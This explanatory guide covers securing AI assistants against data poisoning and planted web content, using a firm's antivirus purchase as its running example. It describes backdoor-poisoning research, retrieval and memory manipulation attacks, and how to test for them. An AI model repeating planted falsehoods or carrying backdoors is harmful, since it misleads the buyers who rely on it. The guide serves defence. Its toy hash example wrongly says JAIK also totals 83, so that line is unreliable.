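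The document builds on CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which covered AI systems that an organisation gets from someone else. Its closest successor is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice on AI supply chains (2025), which the NSA and agencies from six other countries co-signed. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), a March 2026 revision added a recommendation to quarantine and test outside data before adopting it.

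### Controls for data a company holds

Suppose the office manager's firm keeps a folder of antivirus test reports and has its AI assistant consult them. The May 2025 guidance lists ten practices, some of which, such as encryption and secure deletion, mainly protect secrecy. The ones that protect accuracy would work like this:

1. **Trusted sources.** The firm decides which laboratories' reports may go into the folder.
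2. **Provenance records.** Software logs where each report came from and every later change. The log is a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so no one person can alter a report without leaving a trace.
3. **Hashes and signatures.** The software checks that each report matches what the laboratory published. Anyone who revises a report signs the new version.
4. **Access control.** Most staff can read the folder, but only two people can add to it.
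5. **Monitoring.** Someone regularly checks whether the reports or the assistant's answers have changed unexpectedly.

The steps after the first protect a choice the firm has already made. The guidance recommends authoritative sources "to the extent possible" but does not identify which antivirus laboratories the office manager should trust. If the firm picks a bad one, the other controls will preserve that mistake.

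### What a hash detects

A toy example shows how a hash works. Suppose a laboratory publishes a one-word verdict on a product: FAIL. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiply each by its position in the word, and add the results:

FAIL: (1 × 6) + (2 × 1) + (3 × 9) + (4 × 12) = 83

PASS: (1 × 16) + (2 × 1) + (3 × 19) + (4 × 19) = 151

The laboratory publishes the number 83 with its verdict. If someone changes the copy on a download site to PASS, the firm's software calculates 151 and rejects the file. This toy version is easy to defeat because JAIK also gives 83. Real hash functions produce much longer codes, and their designers aim to make it impractical to find two files with the same code.

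An attacker who controls the download site could replace both the verdict and the published number. A digital signature protects against this. The laboratory signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the attacker cannot sign the number 151 in the laboratory's name.

| What happened | Hash matches? | Signature valid for this file? | Is the verdict true? |
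|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory published an honest FAIL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker changed the file to PASS | No | No | No |
| An attacker changed the file and the published hash | Yes | No | No |
| The laboratory corrected a typo but kept the old hash and signature | No | No | Yes |
| The laboratory took a bribe and published PASS | Yes | Yes | No |

The bribed laboratory's false verdict passes both checks because the laboratory signed it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise notes that hashes and signatures compare data only with its source and do not reveal changes made before publication. An invented laboratory could also sign its reports correctly, but the signatures would show that they all came from the same place, which is useful once someone discovers the laboratory is fake.

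### Content credentials show origin, not truth

Content credentials apply the same idea to pictures, videos and other files. They are signed records attached to a file that can show who made it, what tool they used, and how someone edited it later. The industry group C2PA publishes the technical standard. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and international partners recommend content credentials for tracking where data came from, but quote a warning that the credentials cannot show whether the content is "true".

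In the Talarico videos, for example, credentials from an AI video tool could have shown viewers that no camera recorded the man. But if the operation had filmed a hired actor telling the same lie, the video could have carried genuine credentials. Missing credentials also prove little, because many honest files have none and screenshots don't preserve them. Credentials are also little help with forum comments, which are usually just text from accounts with invented names.

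### Two recommendations to treat with caution

The May 2025 guidance advises developers to add clean training data to "outnumber" poisoned examples if there are few of them. But adding clean data made almost no difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, and it strengthened some of those that Clarke and colleagues planted. A developer who relied on this advice could therefore spend a lot of money and gain nothing, or make the problem worse.

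The guidance also offers a rule for telling an attack from data drift, which is the gradual loss of accuracy as the world moves away from a model's training data. Slow changes probably mean drift, and abrupt ones probably mean an attack. The rule makes sense for attackers who act quickly, but a patient vendor or government could make changes slowly enough to pass as drift.

Suppose the firm asks its assistant 400 test questions a month, and one product appears in 20 answers at first, then in two more each month. Chance alone would move the number by four or five, so nobody comparing one month with the next would notice the rise. After a year, the product appears in 44 answers, which is very unlikely to be chance. The firm should therefore compare each month with the original results as well as with the previous month. It would still have to find the cause, because the product may have improved.

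### Common names for attacks

Suppliers and customers need shared names for attacks to agree on what to test. NIST's classification, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. In these terms, the Cornell Tech attack targets a generative system in use. The attacker wants to damage the integrity of its answers, can edit a public web page, and needs no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

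Each type of attack also has an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. A buyer can ask a supplier which of these attacks it has tested for. That question is harder to evade than whether the product is secure. In December 2026, the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues was still the latest listed on NIST's website.

However, the index has no separate entry for a false claim on a retrieved page. The closest is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), a name that suggests hidden commands. The index also covers only attacks. When the Australian Cyber Security Centre matched its own list of risks to NIST's numbers, it could not assign one to low-quality or biased data, because nobody intends the harm. A supplier could therefore test a model against every entry and still sell one that favours famous brands or repeats state media.

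MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, maintains another catalogue, ATLAS, which organises attacks by what the attacker is trying to do at each step. This makes it useful for planning a realistic test. The Australian guidance as a whole corresponds to the ATLAS entry for AI supply chain compromise. A security team can use both catalogues to find attacks it has overlooked.

### Legal duties in December 2026

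The EU's AI Act goes further than the voluntary guidance because it names data poisoning in law. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their output by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. Makers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

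But Article 15 does not apply yet, because an amendment signed in July 2026 and published on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex, postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

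The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows what applies already:

| Rules | Whom they bind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and CISA guidance, NIST classification | Nobody | Voluntary |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Developers of those models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| AI Act transparency rules, including marking AI-generated content | Mainly makers of AI systems | In force since August 2026; generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output |
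| Article 15 | Makers of high-risk systems | Not yet in force |

In the EU AI Act, the rules for general-purpose models are the most relevant to a chatbot. They are why OpenAI published its summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data. Article 55 also requires cybersecurity for the most powerful of these models, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

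Even in 2028, Article 15 will probably not help the office manager, because a chatbot that recommends antivirus software is unlikely to count as high-risk. The article also doesn't mention retrieval or saved memory. A lawyer could argue that a planted web page is among the "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but someone who posts a forum comment that the site's owner allowed is not obviously an unauthorised person exploiting a vulnerability. Because the article focuses on attacks by outsiders, it gives little protection against a bias that the developer chose.

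### From training data to a purchase

Suppose the office manager's firm needs security software for 200 laptops and uses an assistant that a supplier has built on another company's model. The firm and its suppliers can each apply controls, but none of them can cover every stage alone.

| Stage | Control | Who can apply it | Evidence it leaves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Record sources, check hashes, filter | Model developer | Summary of sources, results of filter tests | Pages that were false from the start |
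| Fine-tuning data | Sign each dataset and revision | Developer or supplier | Signed list of changes | Bias in approved examples |
| System prompt | Require a second person's approval | Supplier | Every version, with names and dates | A bias that the managers want |
| Saved memory | Turn it off for purchasing | The firm | Record of the settings | Staff who use personal accounts |
| Retrieved pages | Allow only approved sources, save what the model read | Supplier or the firm | Dated copies with hashes | False claims on approved sites |
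| Answer | Repeat the question, ask an independent model | The firm | Answers with model versions | Errors that both models share |
| Final decision | Have a colleague decide without seeing the AI's answer | The firm | Written reasons and sources | Gaps in both people's knowledge |

Suppose a fraudster invents a testing laboratory, gives it a professional website, and publishes a signed report that ranks a fake product first. The report passes the hash and signature checks. The approved list blocks it, unless an employee has added the laboratory because its site looked convincing. Access control then helps, because a second person has to approve the addition and might ask how long the laboratory has existed. If that person approves it too, the colleague who reviews the purchase could still catch the fake by looking for the product in other laboratories' results.

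An honest mistake by a real laboratory is harder to catch, because the laboratory belongs on the list, its signature is valid, and the second model may have used the same report. Only the reviewer is likely to notice the mistake, and only by consulting a different laboratory, so the firm should record which sources the reviewer used.

Taking all of these steps makes sense when buying 200 laptops, but not when buying a mouse. For small purchases, turning off the AI's memory and buying only from known sellers would remove much of the risk with little effort.

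### What to demand from a supplier

The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives buyers a key question for each risk, such as how the supplier makes sure that nobody has tampered with its training data. A salesperson can answer that question with a few reassuring sentences, so the buyer should ask for documents and rights as well. The centre recommends several of these. For an assistant that gives purchasing advice, the contract could require:

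- a bill of materials naming the underlying model, its version and its known training sources
- notice before the supplier changes the model, system prompt or search provider
- records of the pages and saved memories behind each answer
- prompt reports of security incidents, including those at the supplier's own suppliers
- the right to audit the product and run tests on it
- a ban on using the firm's conversations for training

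NSA, CISA, FBI and international partners also suggest that buyers require a certificate that a model's training data contains no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a developer who never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. The agencies also suggest, more usefully, that developers describe how they filter data and provide test results showing that the filters work. They admit that filtering at web scale is still a "best-effort endeavor", so buyers should trust a supplier less if it promises perfectly clean data.

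The Australian centre wrote its advice for governments and large organisations, and a small firm cannot negotiate a special contract with OpenAI or Google. The office manager can still compare what suppliers publish and prefer one that names its model and shows its sources. The firm could also buy through a reseller or trade association that has negotiated such terms for all its customers.

### Testing with planted falsehoods

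The Australian guidance recommends testing a model before adoption and periodically afterwards. General accuracy tests would miss most of the manipulation that matters to a buyer, so the firm or its supplier should also plant falsehoods and see whether the assistant repeats them. They must do this in a private copy of the search results or documents, as the Cornell Tech team did, to avoid misleading other people.

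A test might include a forum thread about an invented product, a report from a nonexistent laboratory, and a document that tries to save a preference in the assistant's memory. For each one, the testers ask the same question with and without the planted text. They should also include some true but surprising claims, such as a good result for a little-known product. Otherwise, an assistant that rejected everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

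Variety matters more than repetition. Suppose the testers try 20 different falsehoods 15 times each, and the assistant repeats none of them in 300 attempts. That sounds like a failure rate below 1%, which would be right if the attempts were independent. But the 15 attempts with one falsehood are very similar. If they count as a single test, the testers have only 20 results. The highest failure rate p that is reasonably consistent with no failures in 20 tests is:

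(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p ≈ 14%

The assistant could therefore still be vulnerable to about one in seven falsehoods of this kind. The firm would learn much more by adding 40 new falsehoods than by repeating the old ones another 300 times. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of falsehood the testers thought of, and an attacker who can see the assistant's answers will keep adapting the text.

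The firm should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its search provider. It also needs to protect the questions and earlier results, because the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data. Hashes and access controls suit this job because the firm wrote the test and knows what the original contained. The firm should also keep some questions secret from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the assistant to pass them.

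### Reporting and recovery

A firm that discovers a planted answer may not know whom to tell. In the US, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, gives voluntary guidance on AI incidents, but it covers agents that act without instructions and excludes actions directed by an attacker. In the EU, the amendment on EUR-Lex requires makers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision to report serious incidents to that office. A bad antivirus recommendation would rarely qualify. The contract therefore needs to define planted content as an incident, name a contact and set a deadline for a reply.

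Recovery depends on records that the firm kept before anything went wrong. Suppose it learns in June that a report it added to the folder in January came from the invented laboratory. It could then:

1. block the report, but keep a copy as evidence
2. search the provenance ledger for anything else from the same source
3. find every answer that used the report, and every purchase that followed
4. delete summaries and saved memories based on it
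5. repeat the planted-falsehood test before using the assistant for purchases again
6. tell the supplier and anyone else who may have relied on the report

If the records show that 40 answers used the report and three led to purchases, the firm has to reconsider only those three purchases. Without records, it would have to review every software purchase since January. If it has already installed the fake product, it also has an ordinary security breach to deal with, and correcting the assistant's answers will not remove the software.

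The firm cannot remove a falsehood that the model learned in training, but it can add a check that blocks the false claim, or switch models while the developer investigates. Switching is much easier if the firm has already tested an alternative. The May 2025 guidance tells developers to stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check, then audit the whole database. This is expensive, but less so than finding the change after the model is in use.

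### Questions that go to the open web

These controls work best for data that an organisation owns, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't have on file. NSA, CISA, FBI and international partners acknowledge that web-crawled data has no original version to hash. They recommend looking for agreement among many websites instead, a test that the widely copied fake customer-service numbers could have passed. They also advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it until a trust infrastructure exists. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most chatbots, because their developers train them on web-crawled data.

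A company can have its AI assistant answer important questions from sources the company has chosen instead of the open web. It cannot verify everything written about antivirus software, but it can choose five laboratories, store their reports and have the assistant use only those. An airline can do the same for its customers by publishing a signed list of its phone numbers for AI developers to check. It is also worth saving a hashed copy of each web page the assistant reads. The hash won't show that the page was true, but it will let the company prove later what the assistant read, even if the attacker has since deleted the page.

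A short list of approved sources works for a company's regular purchases and for facts that have an official source. It does not help much with breaking news, such as the accusation against Talarico, or with subjects that no reliable organisation covers. It also favours established products, because a new company may wait months for its first laboratory test.

The office manager can reduce that disadvantage by splitting the task in two. The assistant first searches the open web for possible products, including new ones, and then compares them using only the reports in the folder. A planted forum comment could still get a fake product onto the list, but the assistant would find no test results for it in the second step. If a new product looks promising, the firm could try it on a few spare laptops or ask one of the laboratories to test it.
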